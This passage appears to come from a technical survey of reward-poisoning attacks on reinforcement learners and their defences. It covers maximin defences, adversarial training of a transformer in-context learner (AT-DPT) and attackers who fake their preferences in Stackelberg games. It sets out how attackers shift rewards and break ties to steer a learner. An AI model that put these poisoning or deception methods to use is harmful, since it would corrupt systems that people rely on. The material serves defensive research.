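If p is below 1/2, the last term is negative and the reward falls without limit as a grows. If p is 1/2 or more, the worst case is a = 0, which gives 0.6 − 0.2p. The learner does best with p = 1/2, which guarantees 0.5. Since the true rewards are 1 and 0, it earns 0.5, while the trusting learner earns nothing.

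Always playing A would have earned 1, but the learner can't rule out that there was no attack and B is better, in which case A would earn only 0.4. The even mix would still be best if the true rewards couldn't be arbitrarily bad. For example, if the learner knew that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a could be at most 0.6, and the best choice would be the same.

The same reasoning works in any environment that fits the assumptions. For each tied change, let d be the difference in occupancies that appears in the formula for R. If a policy's occupancy ψ has d · ψ ≥ 0 for every tied change, its worst case is the one where nobody attacked. If d · ψ is negative for even one of them, its worst case is unboundedly bad. The learner therefore solves

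maximise ψ · R̂ subject to d · ψ ≥ 0 for every tied change,

over all occupancies that some policy can produce. Those occupancies satisfy a set of linear equations, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. To turn the solution into a policy, the learner divides each ψ(s, a) by the total for state s, which gives the probability of action a there. On a laptop with 4 GB of memory, the defence took 1.83 seconds for an environment with 100 states, and computing the attack took 0.13 seconds.

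When actions affect only the reward and not the next state, the solution is simple. In each state, the learner chooses with equal probability among the action that looks best and every action that looks worse by exactly the margin. In the paper's example with seven actions, the best is truly worth 10, another is worth 9, and the attacker's target is worth 3. With a margin of 1, the smallest successful attack raises the target to 8 and lowers the two better actions to 7. It leaves the other four alone because they are already worth less than 7. The learner mixes the three altered actions equally and earns 22/3, or about 7.3, while a trusting learner would earn 3.

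### What the defence guarantees

The main guarantee is that the policy's true score is at least as high as its observed score. The learner can calculate this lower bound without access to the true rewards, and no policy has a higher one given the information available. The target policy has no lower bound, because some plausible true rewards make it arbitrarily bad.

That doesn't settle how the defence compares with simply following the target policy in a particular case. Define a policy's loss as the best possible true score minus its own. Let D be the target's observed score minus the defence policy's. The 2021 paper proves that

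loss of defence ≤ the larger of D and k × (loss of target + e) + D − e,

where k is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how much the actions affect later states. If they don't affect them at all, k is 1/2. In the two-action example, the target's loss is 1 and D is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the bound is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.5. The defence's actual loss is also 0.5.

This bound holds only if, for every tied change, d · ψ is at least as large for the defence policy as for the target policy. If this condition fails, the defence can be arbitrarily worse than the target under some plausible true rewards, although the floor on its true score still holds. Banihashem and colleagues give a simpler sufficient test. The largest effect that changing one of the target's actions has on the share of time spent in any state must be no more than the square of the smallest share that any policy spends in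 any state. With nine states, the smallest share is at most 1/9, so the effect can be at most about 0.012. Few environments in which actions substantially affect the time spent in each state will pass this test.

The factor of 1/2 can't be improved in general. Suppose the target appears to be worth 0.2 and ten other actions all appear to be worth 0. Any policy the learner chooses plays at least one of those ten with probability 1/10 or less. The true rewards may be 1 for that action, −0.8 for the target and 0 for the rest. The target policy then loses 1.8, and the learner loses at least 0.9. With more actions and larger rewards, no defence can guarantee a loss much below half the target's.

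### Simulations

The paper's first test is a chain of four states with true rewards of −2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The learner can go left or right. It moves as intended 90% of the time and otherwise lands in one of the other states at random. The best policy moves back and forth between the two middle states. The attacker wants the learner to go right everywhere, which keeps it in the last state most of the time. To make this look attractive, the attacker raises the reward for going right in the last state from −0.5 to 0.19, among other changes. The margin e is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99.

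| Policy | Score under true rewards | Score under observed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| Attacker's target | −0.42 | 0.11 |
| Defence | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The text below this table matches the target's two scores with the wrong rewards, both in the 2021 paper and in the journal version, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023). The table is correct, and calculating the score from the true rewards also gives about −0.42.

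The defence recovers about three-fifths of the loss caused by the attack. It turns left in the third state 94% of the time, which keeps it mostly out of the last state, but once there it still goes right like the target. The chain fails the simpler test for the relative bound by a wide margin. Policies can spend as little as about 4% of their time in the first state, so the test requires that a single change of action shift the time spent in any state by less than 0.2 percentage points, but turning left in the third state shifts it by tens of percentage points. The defence still does far better than the target.

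Banihashem and colleagues ran two larger tests, a navigation task with 9 states and a grid with 18. Under the true rewards, the attacker's target policy scored −0.26 in the navigation task, compared with 0.45 for the best policy. In the grid, the target policy scored −1.75, compared with −0.70 for the best. The defence scored clearly higher than the target policy in both tests, as long as the learner did not underestimate the attacker's margin.

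The experiments also included random noise, because the method depends on exact ties and real reward estimates rarely have any. The defence still worked fairly well when noise was added to the rewards before the attack, since the attacker still created exact ties. Noise added after the attack did more harm because it broke those ties. By default, the learner counted two gaps as equal if they differed by no more than 0.0001. Raising this tolerance to 0.1 helped when there was noise, but without noise it can lower the score, because the learner then includes actions that the attacker never pushed down. In every case the defence did better than the target policy. The paper leaves open how to choose the tolerance.

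### When the learner doesn't know the margin

So far the learner has known e, but it can also infer e from the observed rewards if the attacker changed anything. In that case, the smallest gap between the target's observed score and that of any single-change alternative is exactly e. In the two-action example, the learner can see from the observed rewards that e is 0.2.

What it can't read off is whether there was an attack, because honest rewards have a smallest gap too. Banihashem and colleagues therefore give the learner an upper bound E on the margins it considers possible. There are three cases:

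- If there was an attack and E is at least e, the learner uses exactly the policy it would have used if it had known e. Setting E too high does no harm here.
- If there was an attack and E is below e, the learner concludes that the rewards are honest and adopts the target policy.
- If there was no attack, the learner plays the best policy as long as E is below the smallest gap. Otherwise it hedges against an attack that never happened.

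Suppose the rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 are honest. A learner with E = 0.5 plays each action half the time and earns 0.5 instead of 0.6. With two actions, the needless loss is half the gap, so it can't exceed E/2. When there are many states and actions don't affect the next state, the proven limit on the loss is E times the number of states, which can be large.

The right size for E also depends on the size of the environment, because the margin applies to the overall score. If the learner spends 1% of its time in a state, a margin of 0.2 corresponds to a reward gap of 20 in that state, so a margin that seems small may cover every gap that could occur.

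### An attacker who does slightly more than necessary

The most serious objection is that an attacker who knows about this defence can avoid it with a slightly larger attack. Suppose the learner assumes that e is exactly 0.2. The attacker uses a margin of 0.3 instead, which makes the attack only 8% larger, and the learner sees 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B. No alternative is exactly 0.2 behind B, so the list of plausible true rewards contains only the observed ones. The learner concludes that the rewards are unaltered, plays B and earns nothing.

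An upper bound repairs this particular weakness. With E = 0.5, the learner sees a gap of 0.3, treats it as a possible attack and goes back to the even mix. The attacker now needs a margin above 0.5, which takes a bigger change. But each increase in E also raises what the learner may lose when nobody is attacking:

| Bound E | Total change needed to make the learner always play B | Most the learner can lose if the rewards are honest |
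|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | More than 1.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | More than 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | More than 2 | 0.50 |

If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, a bound of 1 stops the attacker from influencing the learner's choices, because no two rewards can differ by more than 1. But the learner then plays A and B equally often whatever it observes. If B is actually worth 1 and A is worth 0, the learner gives up half the reward it could have earned, even if there is no attacker.

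The best value of E therefore depends on how much the attacker is willing to change the rewards, and the attacker's choice of margin depends on E. Banihashem and colleagues leave this game unsolved. Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) study a version with repeated rounds in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*.

No choice of E helps against an attacker who breaks the ties. For example, there might be a third action, C, with a true reward of 0.4. In the smallest attack with a margin of 0.1, the learner sees rewards of 0.45 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.4 for C. It mixes A and B and earns a true reward of 0.5. The attacker could instead report 0.39, 0.5 and 0.4, which puts C exactly 0.1 behind B and A 0.11 behind. The learner would then infer a margin of 0.1, mistake C for the action the attacker pushed down, and mix B and C. Its true reward would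 be 0.2, although it was supposedly guaranteed at least 0.45. This attack is only 1.4% larger than the smallest one. A tolerance above 0.01 would bring A back into the mix and raise the true reward to about 0.47, but the attacker could respond by pushing A down a little further.

### When the learner has the attacker's costs wrong

Even an attacker that always makes the smallest change that achieves its goal may not measure that change by Euclidean distance. The journal version adds an analysis of what the learner must know about the attacker's measure. If the measure could be anything, no defence has a guarantee, because an attacker that treats all changes as equally large could have started from any rewards.

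The more useful results cover attacks measured by a *p-norm*, including three particular cases. A p-norm raises the size of each change to the power p, adds these powers and takes the p-th root. This gives the total change when p = 1 and the Euclidean distance when p = 2. As p grows, it approaches the largest single change.

| What the learner knows about the attacker's costs | Is there a guaranteed floor? | How hard is the best defence to compute? |
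|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | – |
| A p-norm, with p finite but unknown | Yes | Intractable in general |
| Euclidean distance | Yes | Easy |
| Total change | Yes | Easy |
| Largest single change | Not always | Intractable in general |

The best defence can differ sharply between rows. If the attacker minimises the total change, every way of dividing the 1.2 between A and B is equally good for it. The observed 0.4 and 0.6 might then come from raising B alone, from an arbitrarily low true reward. Any chance of playing B exposes the learner to an unlimited loss, so it should always play A. That guarantees at least 0.4, and A's true reward is 1.

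This policy works for every finite p. An attacker that makes the smallest change it needs never raises the reward of a non-target action, because leaving that reward alone would make the change smaller and put the target further ahead. A policy that avoids the target's action in every state therefore earns at least its observed score. A learner that knows only that the attacker uses some p-norm can easily find the best such policy, though a better defence may exist.

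The argument fails when only the largest change matters to the attacker. Suppose the target appears to be worth 1, three other actions appear to be worth 0, and the margin is 1. The true rewards might be −9 for the target and 10, −10 and −10 for the others. The attacker has to make changes of 10 to put the target ahead of the best action by the margin, and it can then raise the two bad actions by 10 without increasing its largest change. The learner can't tell which of the three other actions is the good one, and replacing 10 with a larger number can make its worst case arbitrarily bad.

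In Banihashem and colleagues' setup, each altered entry in the reward table counts once toward the size of the attack. Jun and colleagues' attacker instead falsifies rewards round by round, and every altered round counts, so it lowers only the rewards of non-target actions. In the two-action example, the learner would then see −0.2 for A and 0 for B. A learner that knows how this attacker works can infer that B is truly worth 0 and that A is worth at least −0.2. Because the worst case for A is −0.2, the maximin choice is B, which is what the attacker wants.

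Here the learner needs some idea of how likely an attack is. Banihashem and colleagues suggest giving the learner prior probabilities for the true rewards, but don't develop this. Suppose the learner thinks A's true reward is 1 with probability 0.25 and the observed −0.2 with probability 0.75. A's expected reward is then 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.10, which is higher than B's certain 0, so the learner should play A.

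## How can a learner prepare for an attacker who responds to its defence?

Banihashem and colleagues designed their defence for one kind of attack, and an attacker who knows this can switch to a slightly different one. If the designer then built a new defence, the attacker could switch again. To avoid this cycle, the learner can judge each policy by how well it does against the attack that works best against it.

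A learner can look for such a policy exactly or approximately. The exact method is to write down the whole game between learner and attacker and solve it, as McMahan and colleagues do. They also argue against relying on what an attacker reveals about its methods, because it might lie to get the learner to adopt a policy that suits the attacker. The approximate method is adversarial training, in which the learner practises against simulated attackers that keep adapting to it.

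### The attacker's best response

In McMahan and colleagues' model, each time step gives the attacker four chances to interfere:

1. The environment is in some state, and the attacker may move it to another.
2. The learner is about to observe the state, and the attacker may show it something else.
3. The learner chooses an action, and the attacker may replace it before it takes effect.
4. The environment produces a reward, and the attacker may change it before the learner receives it.

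At each point the attacker can choose only from a list of feasible changes, such as those that would not arouse suspicion. If the list contains only "no change", the attacker can't interfere at that point.

Suppose the learner follows a fixed policy that depends only on its current observation. The attacker can then treat the learner as part of the environment, because the learner turns each observation into an action with fixed probabilities. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process, with four moves for each time step of the original process. Within each time step, the attacker's state starts as the environment's state, then adds the observation, the action and the reward in turn. After the fourth move, the attacker receives its payoff. A purely hostile attacker gets −r when the learner receives r, and an attacker with a target policy gets 1 whenever the learner's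 action matches that policy.

This larger process is still small enough for standard planning software to solve. A grid of 100 cells with five actions and three possible rewards produces at most 100 + 10,000 + 50,000 + 150,000 states, or about 210,000. If the attacker knows neither the environment nor the policy, it can still find its best response by trial and error with any standard reinforcement learning method. Keeping a fixed policy secret therefore protects the learner only until the attacker has had enough practice.

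### Solving for the defence

McMahan and colleagues find the best defence by letting the learner choose any action instead of following a fixed policy. The third point in the list then becomes two turns, one in which the learner picks an action and one in which the attacker may replace it. This creates a turn-based game, and the learner's best defence is its strategy in a weak Stackelberg equilibrium of that game.

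The easiest case is a purely hostile attacker that can't falsify what the learner observes, in an environment whose state is fully visible and which runs for a known number of steps. The learner can then work backwards from the last step. If the attacker can only replace actions, the value of being in state s at step h is

V_h(s) = max over a, min over a† of [r(s, a†) + average of V_{h+1}(s′)],

where a is the learner's choice, a† is an action the attacker can substitute for it, and s′ is the state that follows a†. For example, suppose a short route is worth 10, but the attacker can divert the learner from it into a pit worth −20. A longer route is worth 7, and there the attacker can only cause a delay that lowers the value to 5. The worst cases are −20 and 5, so the learner takes the longer route.

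The learner gains nothing by randomising here, because the attacker sees which action the learner has drawn before deciding whether to replace it. Acting on a random 79% of "good" reports worked in the report game because the seller had to write its report before the learner's draw.

McMahan and colleagues tested the method on a ten-by-ten grid. The learner starts in the top-left corner, has 20 moves, and earns 1 for each move that ends at the goal in the bottom-right corner. The goal is 18 moves away, so the best possible total is 3. Entering a lava cell gives −20. The attacker can interfere only in two regions, at the top right and the bottom left, and the original best route ran through one of them. The learner's total fell to −100 when the attacker falsified the learner's observations, to −160 when it replaced the learner's actions, and to 0 when it moved the learner to other cells. The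 computed defence still earns 3 on this grid because it takes an equally short path between the two regions.

### When the problem becomes intractable

Finding the best defence against an attacker who can falsify observations is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as problems grow. The proof starts with any decision problem in which different states look the same to the learner, such as a building with two identical-looking rooms where the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. It then treats the building as fully visible but adds an attacker whose only feasible move in each room is to show the learner that same ambiguous view. Finding the best defence is now the same as solving the original problem, which researchers already knew to be NP-hard to solve even approximately, at least for policies without memory.

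McMahan and colleagues state that, if there are no false observations and the number of steps is known, working backwards finds the best defence whatever the attacker wants. But working backwards assumes that the learner will make its best move in every later state, so it rules out threats to do otherwise. This is a difficulty when the attacker has aims of its own.

Suppose the attacker can divert the learner's first move to room X or room Y. In Y the learner earns 10 and the attacker earns 1. In X the learner chooses between an action that gives it 5 and the attacker 2, and one that gives both nothing. Working backwards, the learner would take the 5 in X, so the attacker sends it there. If the learner commits in advance to the second action, the attacker prefers Y and the learner earns 10. The method returns the best defence that the learner would still want to carry out at every step, which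 can be worth less than the best commitment. Against a purely hostile attacker, the two defences are worth the same, because any threat that would hurt the attacker would also help the learner if carried out.

In games without a fixed end, no single commitment may be best for the leader from every starting state. *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (Kudo and Akimoto, 2024) describes a game with two states in which the leader earns a reward only while the follower chooses to stay put. The follower gains by moving, so the leader has to make the other state bad enough to deter it. The leader can do this for either state but not both at once, so its best policy depends on where the game starts. The paper also shows that earlier methods, which solve one step of the game at a time, can settle on a poor policy. Its method improves the leader's result at every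 iteration, but the leader must know the environment and be able to compute the follower's best response.

### What can a false reward do to a fixed policy?

A policy that depends only on the current state takes the same actions whatever rewards it receives. In McMahan and colleagues' model, a false reward doesn't change the environment's next state either, so an attacker can't steer such a policy by changing its rewards once the policy is in use.

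McMahan and colleagues nevertheless include reward attacks, because they score the learner by the reward it receives after any change by the attacker. That makes sense if the attack is a kind of theft. Suppose a courier earns 1 for job A and 0.6 for job B, and a thief can take 0.8 from the payment for A but nothing from B. The courier keeps only 0.2 for A, so B is the better job.

If the thief can only falsify the courier's bank statement, the money still arrives in full. The true rewards remain 1 and 0.6, so the courier should choose A. A defence that maximises the worst-case observed reward would choose B and give up 0.4 of true reward. Before using the exact method against reward attacks, a designer therefore has to find out whether the attacker changes the learner's actual rewards or only the rewards it observes.

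False readings matter again once the learner's behaviour depends on past rewards. Zhang and colleagues distinguish attacks at test time, when the policy no longer changes, from attacks during training, which change the policy itself. Against a Q-learner, each state in their attacker's decision process has to include the learner's whole table of Q-values. Those values can be any real numbers, so there are infinitely many states. They therefore used neural networks to search for good attacks instead of solving the process exactly.

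McMahan and colleagues' construction also extends to learners with limited memory, by adding the contents of that memory to the attacker's state. The size of the problem then depends on how many histories the learner could remember. In a bandit with five actions and two possible rewards, each round has ten possible outcomes, so there are ten billion possible histories after ten rounds. The problem is far too large to solve for a learner that remembers hundreds of rounds.

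### Limiting the damage without finding the best attack

A designer may be able to limit what any attacker can achieve without working out the best attack. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that updates its parameters θ after each new piece of data. With a fixed probability, the attacker supplies that piece, after seeing everything that has happened so far. As in the models above, the attacker faces a Markov decision process, here with θ as the state.

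Let g(θ) be the attacker's gain when the parameters are θ, and let θ′ be the parameters after the next update. Choose any function λ. Bose and colleagues prove that the attacker's long-run average gain is at most the largest value, over all θ and all permitted false data, of

g(θ) + average of λ(θ′) − λ(θ).

In the long run, the average of λ is the same before and after an update, so the last two terms cancel and leave the average gain. An average can't exceed the largest value, so the bound holds for every attacker. A badly chosen λ still gives a valid bound, but one too high to be useful.

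Suppose the shop's software keeps a running estimate θ of product B's click rate and moves it a fraction η of the way towards each new result. Honest visitors, who see 90% of the displays, click 4% of the time. The attacker controls the other 10% and wants the estimate to be high, so g(θ) = θ. With λ(θ) = θ/η, the expression simplifies to 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1z, where z is 1 if the attacker clicks and 0 if it doesn't. This is at most 0.136, so the estimate can't average more than 13.6%, however the attacker times its clicks.

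Bose and colleagues use such bounds to choose a system's settings. They minimise the sum of the expected loss without an attack and κ times the bound on the damage. A larger κ gives more weight to safety. So far they have made this practical only for estimating averages and for simple linear classifiers, so it doesn't yet cover a learner that chooses its own actions.

### Training against a population of attackers

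Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) use the approximate approach in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*. Their learner is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It reads a record of its past states, actions and rewards (its context) and outputs a probability for each action. Its parameters stay fixed during use, but it learns within the context by changing its behaviour as the record grows. An attacker can therefore steer it by falsifying rewards in the record.

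Lee and colleagues introduced the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) in 2023. They train it on many different tasks to predict the best action from a record of play, so it acquires a learning rule suited to that family of tasks. Sasnauskas and colleagues build on it with AT-DPT, an adversarially trained version.

The attacks follow Huber's 1964 contamination model. In each round, with probability ε, the learner sees a reward chosen by the attacker instead of the true reward. The attacker knows the state, the action and the true reward. An adaptive attacker also sees the record of earlier rounds. The learner doesn't know which rewards are false.

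The learner wants the highest total true reward, averaged over tasks. The attacker in each task maximises

−(expected total true reward) − 10 × max(0, ‖m‖ − B),

where m lists the average change to the reward of each action in each state, ‖m‖ is its Euclidean length, and B is the budget. A similar penalty discourages false rewards that vary too much. The attacker can exceed its budget, but it pays for doing so.

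Sasnauskas and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium in which the learner's parameters are the best response to the whole population of attackers, and each attacker is the best response to the learner in its own task. At such an equilibrium, no other attack within the budget could reduce the learner's true reward any further. Training tries to approach it as follows:

1. Pretrain the transformer on records without false rewards.
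2. Draw 200 tasks and give each one its own attacker.
3. Let the learner play every task while the attackers falsify a share ε of its rewards. Keep a corrupted record for the learner and a clean one for the attackers.
4. Update each attacker by REINFORCE, a method that makes choices more likely if a high payoff followed them.
5. Train the learner to predict the best action from the corrupted record. An oracle, meaning a source that knows the right answer, supplies the best action.
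6. Return to step 3, for 20 rounds in the main bandit experiment.

After training, the learner plays new tasks with its parameters fixed and no oracle. If training has worked, the learner has learned what true rewards usually look like in these tasks and how attackers usually change them. For instance, when all true averages lie between 0 and 1, a cluster of rewards around −2 is almost certainly false.

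### Results in bandit tasks

In the main experiment, each task has five actions. Their average rewards are drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the rewards have noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The learner plays 500 rounds, the attacker controls 40% of the rewards, and B is 3. The attacker chooses a fixed amount to add to or subtract from each action's reward. A learner that picked actions at random would have a regret of about 167.

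The comparison includes Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best given the data so far. Two of the other methods are designed to resist corruption: a robust version of Thompson sampling, and crUCB, a version of UCB that discards the highest and lowest rewards of each action before averaging. Sasnauskas and colleagues tuned both because the published versions did worse. The table gives regret measured in true rewards.

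| Learner | Attacker trained against this learner | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| crUCB | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

AT-DPT loses far less than the other methods to trained attackers. It is slightly worse than ordinary DPT when nobody attacks, and worse than every other method in the table under the random attack, which adds random amounts to the rewards within the same budget.

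A short calculation suggests why crUCB does so poorly, even though its designers built it for this contamination model. With 40% of rewards corrupt, it discards the lowest and highest 40% of each action's rewards. If the attacker makes every false reward very low, the first cut removes all the false rewards, but the second removes the highest two-thirds of the honest ones. The remaining rewards average about 0.33 below the truth. The best two actions differ by only 0.17 on average, so this error is often large enough to reverse their order. A learner that knows the attacker shifts rewards by a fixed amount can do better, because the rewards then form two clusters and the larger one contains the honest rewards.

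AT-DPT's advantage also grows with the amount of corruption. In a separate run with attackers trained against AT-DPT, its regret rose from 14.1 with 10% of rewards corrupted to 22.8 with 40%, while crUCB's rose from 18.9 to 88.4.

These attackers all set their changes in advance. Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained adaptive attackers, transformers that read the record of play before choosing each false reward.

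| Learner | Adaptive attacker | Fixed attacker | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT trained against adaptive attackers | 37.1 | 38.0 | 21.3 |
| AT-DPT trained against fixed attackers | 88.1 | 22.8 | 13.8 |
| crUCB | 85.1 | 88.4 | 15.8 |
| Thompson sampling | 90.2 | 106.3 | 9.1 |

In this table, both the adaptive and the fixed attackers trained against AT-DPT. The version of AT-DPT trained only against fixed attackers did no better than crUCB against an adaptive one. Training against adaptive attackers reduced that regret from 88.1 to 37.1, but this version had higher regret in the other two cases. With no attack, its regret was more than twice that of Thompson sampling. The results with adaptive attackers varied between runs, with a margin of error of about 20 points for most learners.

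### Results in tasks with several states

In Darkroom2, the learner moves around a five-by-five grid for 200 steps and sees only its own position. One hidden cell gives a reward of 1 for each step spent there, and another gives 2. The attacker can raise or lower the reward by 1 in 40% of steps. The figures are total true rewards, so higher is better.

| Learner | Attacker trained against this learner | No attack |
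|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 242.2 | 267.4 |
| DPT | 143.5 | 306.8 |
| Natural policy gradient | 228.9 | 241.7 |
| Q-learning | 224.7 | 225.6 |

Adversarial training raised the reward under attack by almost 100 points but lowered it by about 39 points, or 13%, when nobody attacked. Natural policy gradient, a standard method that adjusts the policy directly, came close to AT-DPT under attack. However, natural policy gradient and Q-learning had 100 episodes to learn each grid before the test, whereas AT-DPT has to learn each new grid within a single episode. With only 10% of steps corrupted, Q-learning did better than AT-DPT (280.1 versus 269.9) against the attackers trained on AT-DPT.

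One attack midway through training shows how a learner can fail on unfamiliar data. The attacker added 1 to the reward of the best cell, so the learner saw a 3, a value that never occurred in pretraining. This made the best cell look even better, but the learner stopped at a low-reward cell instead. After the next round of training, it ignored the same attack.

Sasnauskas and colleagues also tried a three-dimensional task in which the learner sees small images and must find the correct box out of four. With 40% of rewards corrupted, AT-DPT earned 104.8 against its own attackers, compared with 70.2 for DPT. Without an attack, the two earned about the same.

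### Did training reach an equilibrium?

Sasnauskas and colleagues don't prove that their training converges to an equilibrium, and their results suggest that it didn't in the bandit tasks. If the trained attackers were best responses, no other attack of the same kind and budget could do more harm on average. But AT-DPT incurred 38.7 points of regret under the random attack and only 24.2 under the trained attackers. Part of the gap may arise because each test used attackers trained against a copy of AT-DPT from a different run.

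That explanation doesn't apply to Thompson sampling, which has no trained parameters and so is the same in every run. It lost 94.3 points to the attackers trained against it but 106.3 to those trained against AT-DPT, so training attackers directly against Thompson sampling had not produced the strongest attack on it.

A third sign comes from linear bandits, in which an action's average reward is a weighted sum of its known features. AT-DPT had lower regret when attackers trained on it corrupted 20% of rewards (1.4) than when there was no attack (3.9). The attackers may have changed rewards in a regular way, for example by always lowering the best action's reward, and AT-DPT may have learned to use this as a clue. Similarly, a learner in the report game can learn as much from a report that is nearly always false as from one that is nearly always true.

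AT-DPT's low regret therefore shows that it resists the attackers found during training, but doesn't put an upper limit on the harm a better attacker could do.

### What the training takes for granted

The method needs the true rewards and the best action for every training task. A designer with a good simulator has both, but the shop doesn't know in advance which of its products will earn the most real clicks. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced a random 30% of the oracle's answers with the second-best action, AT-DPT's regret rose from 24.2 to 41.2 under attack and from 13.0 to 25.9 without an attack. They suggest training on stored records with simulated attacks, but those records would still need true rewards and nearly optimal actions.

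Training also prepares the learner only for tasks like those it practised on. Sasnauskas and colleagues attribute part of AT-DPT's advantage to what it learned in training about which rewards are plausible. If the real tasks have a different range of rewards, the learner may treat true rewards as false.

A learner may also face attackers that differ from those it trained against. Some differences did little harm. AT-DPT coped well with attackers trained against other methods. When it was trained with an attack budget of 1, its regret against attackers trained against it was 28.5 at a budget of 3 and 34.9 at a budget of 5. But under a random attack with a budget of 5, its regret was 69.8, compared with 41.9 for crUCB.

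No amount of training would prepare a learner for some attackers. In the five-action bandit, 60% of each action's observed rewards are honest and the attacker chooses the other 40%. If the attacker could draw false rewards from any distribution, instead of shifting true ones by a fixed amount, it could make two actions look identical by giving each one the rewards that the other produces more often. When the two honest distributions differ in a share d of their area, this takes 0.6d of the observed rewards. The attacker controls 0.4, so it succeeds whenever d is at most two-thirds. With this experiment's noise, that includes any two actions whose true averages differ by less than about 0.58. The best two differ by only 0.17 on average. As in the mirror-image argument, every learner would see the same data whichever of the two was better. AT-DPT's regret of 24.2 therefore depends on the attacker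 using fixed shifts.

The designer has to decide which attackers to train the learner against, and any choice makes it perform somewhat worse against the others. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest mixing fixed and adaptive attackers and varying the share of corrupt rewards, but they haven't tested this. Nika and colleagues let the learner choose its own defence setting and adjust it from round to round using feedback on its true reward.

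## What if an opponent fakes its own preferences?

In the report game, acting on 79% of "good" reports kept the seller honest because a false report lowered the seller's payoff by 0.8. A learner that doesn't know the size of this loss could try to estimate it by acting on a different percentage each week and noting when the seller starts to lie. But a seller who understands the experiment can choose when to lie to make the loss look larger or smaller than it is.

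Gan, Xu and colleagues call this *imitative deception* in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019). The follower consistently behaves as if it had another type's payoffs. The learner can't detect the deception from the follower's behaviour, because an honest follower with those payoffs would behave the same way. The rewards the learner sees may all be genuine, but it chooses its commitment based on a mistaken belief about what the follower wants.

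### Two targets and one guard

Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) work through a small security game in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*. The learner is a defender with one guard and two targets, A and B. It loses 1 if an attack succeeds and nothing if the guard stops it. The attacker earns 3 for a successful attack on A, 1 for one on B, and 0 if the guard stops it. The defender commits to a *coverage*, the probability of guarding each target, and the attacker sees the coverage before choosing a target.

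If the guard covers A with probability c and B with probability 1 − c, the attacker expects a payoff of 3(1 − c) from attacking A and c from attacking B. These are equal at c = 3/4. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker breaks this tie in the defender's favour by attacking A, which is guarded three-quarters of the time.

A defender that doesn't know the attacker's payoffs can find this coverage by trial. When it covers A 60% of the time, an honest attacker attacks A (for an expected payoff of 1.2, against 0.6 for B), so A needs more protection. At 80%, the attacker attacks B (0.8, against 0.6 for A), so A has too much protection. The defender approaches 3/4 by repeatedly halving the interval.

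Now suppose the attacker pretends that A is worth only 1 to it. It attacks whichever target has less coverage, so the defender's search ends at c = 1/2. The attacker then attacks A.

| Attacker's behaviour | Coverage of A and B | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3/4 and 1/4 | −1/4 | 3/4 |
| Pretends A is worth 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | −1/2 | 3/2 |

The attacker loses by lying only during the search. At 60% coverage, for example, it has to attack B and give up 0.6. Gan and colleagues leave these losses out because they assume that the search is short compared with how long the defender uses its result. They also assume that the attacker keeps acting on its fake preferences afterwards. In this game it loses nothing by doing so, because A really is its best target at equal coverage.

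### Why the defender learns nothing useful

With the faked payoff, the attacker seems to gain exactly what the defender loses, so the defender believes that the game is zero-sum. Gan and colleagues prove that in every security game of this kind, one of the attacker's best lies makes the defender learn a maximin strategy. If the maximin strategy covers every target some but not all of the time, every best lie has this effect, and pretending that the game is zero-sum is one of these lies.

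In the two-target game, the defender can guarantee itself −1/2 against any attacker by splitting the guard's time evenly. Whatever it learns, it will only settle on a commitment that it expects to yield at least that much, so the target it expects the attacker to choose must have coverage of at least 1/2. The attacker can therefore never get more than 3/2 from A or 1/2 from B. It already gets 3/2 from the zero-sum lie, so no other lie can do better.

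The defender could have worked out the even split from its own payoffs before the first trial. All its learning has gained it nothing.

Outside knowledge about the attacker limits the damage. If the defender knows that every possible attacker values A at least twice as much as B, behaving as if the game were zero-sum would expose the lie. The attacker then does best by pretending that A is worth exactly twice as much as B. The defender learns to cover A two-thirds of the time and gets −1/3, which is closer to the −1/4 it gets against an honest attacker than to −1/2.

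### The best lie in other games

In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) study Stackelberg games with finitely many actions, where an outcome is a leader's strategy paired with a follower's response. They prove that in any such game, the follower can make the leader learn a given outcome by lying if and only if that outcome gives the leader at least its maximin payoff.

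The "only if" part is the argument from the two-target game, since a leader never settles for less than it can guarantee. For the other direction, the follower invents preferences under which any strategy more attractive to the leader than x would provoke a response that hurts the leader. A computer can construct a suitable table of fake payoffs in polynomial time. To find its best lie, the follower takes each response j in turn and solves

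maximise u_F(x, j) subject to u_L(x, j) ≥ M,

where u_F is the follower's true payoff and u_L is the leader's. Each of these problems is a linear program, and the follower picks the best of the solutions.

One example amounts to bargaining over a prize worth 1. The leader announces the probability x with which it will keep the prize if the follower accepts. If the follower refuses, the leader gets nothing and the follower gets 0.1 elsewhere. Against an honest follower, the leader announces 0.9, and the follower accepts and gets 0.1 on average. If the follower instead acts as though it could get 0.99 elsewhere, the leader learns to announce 0.01, and the follower gets 0.99 on average. By lying, the follower can multiply its payoff by a larger factor when its real alternative is worse.

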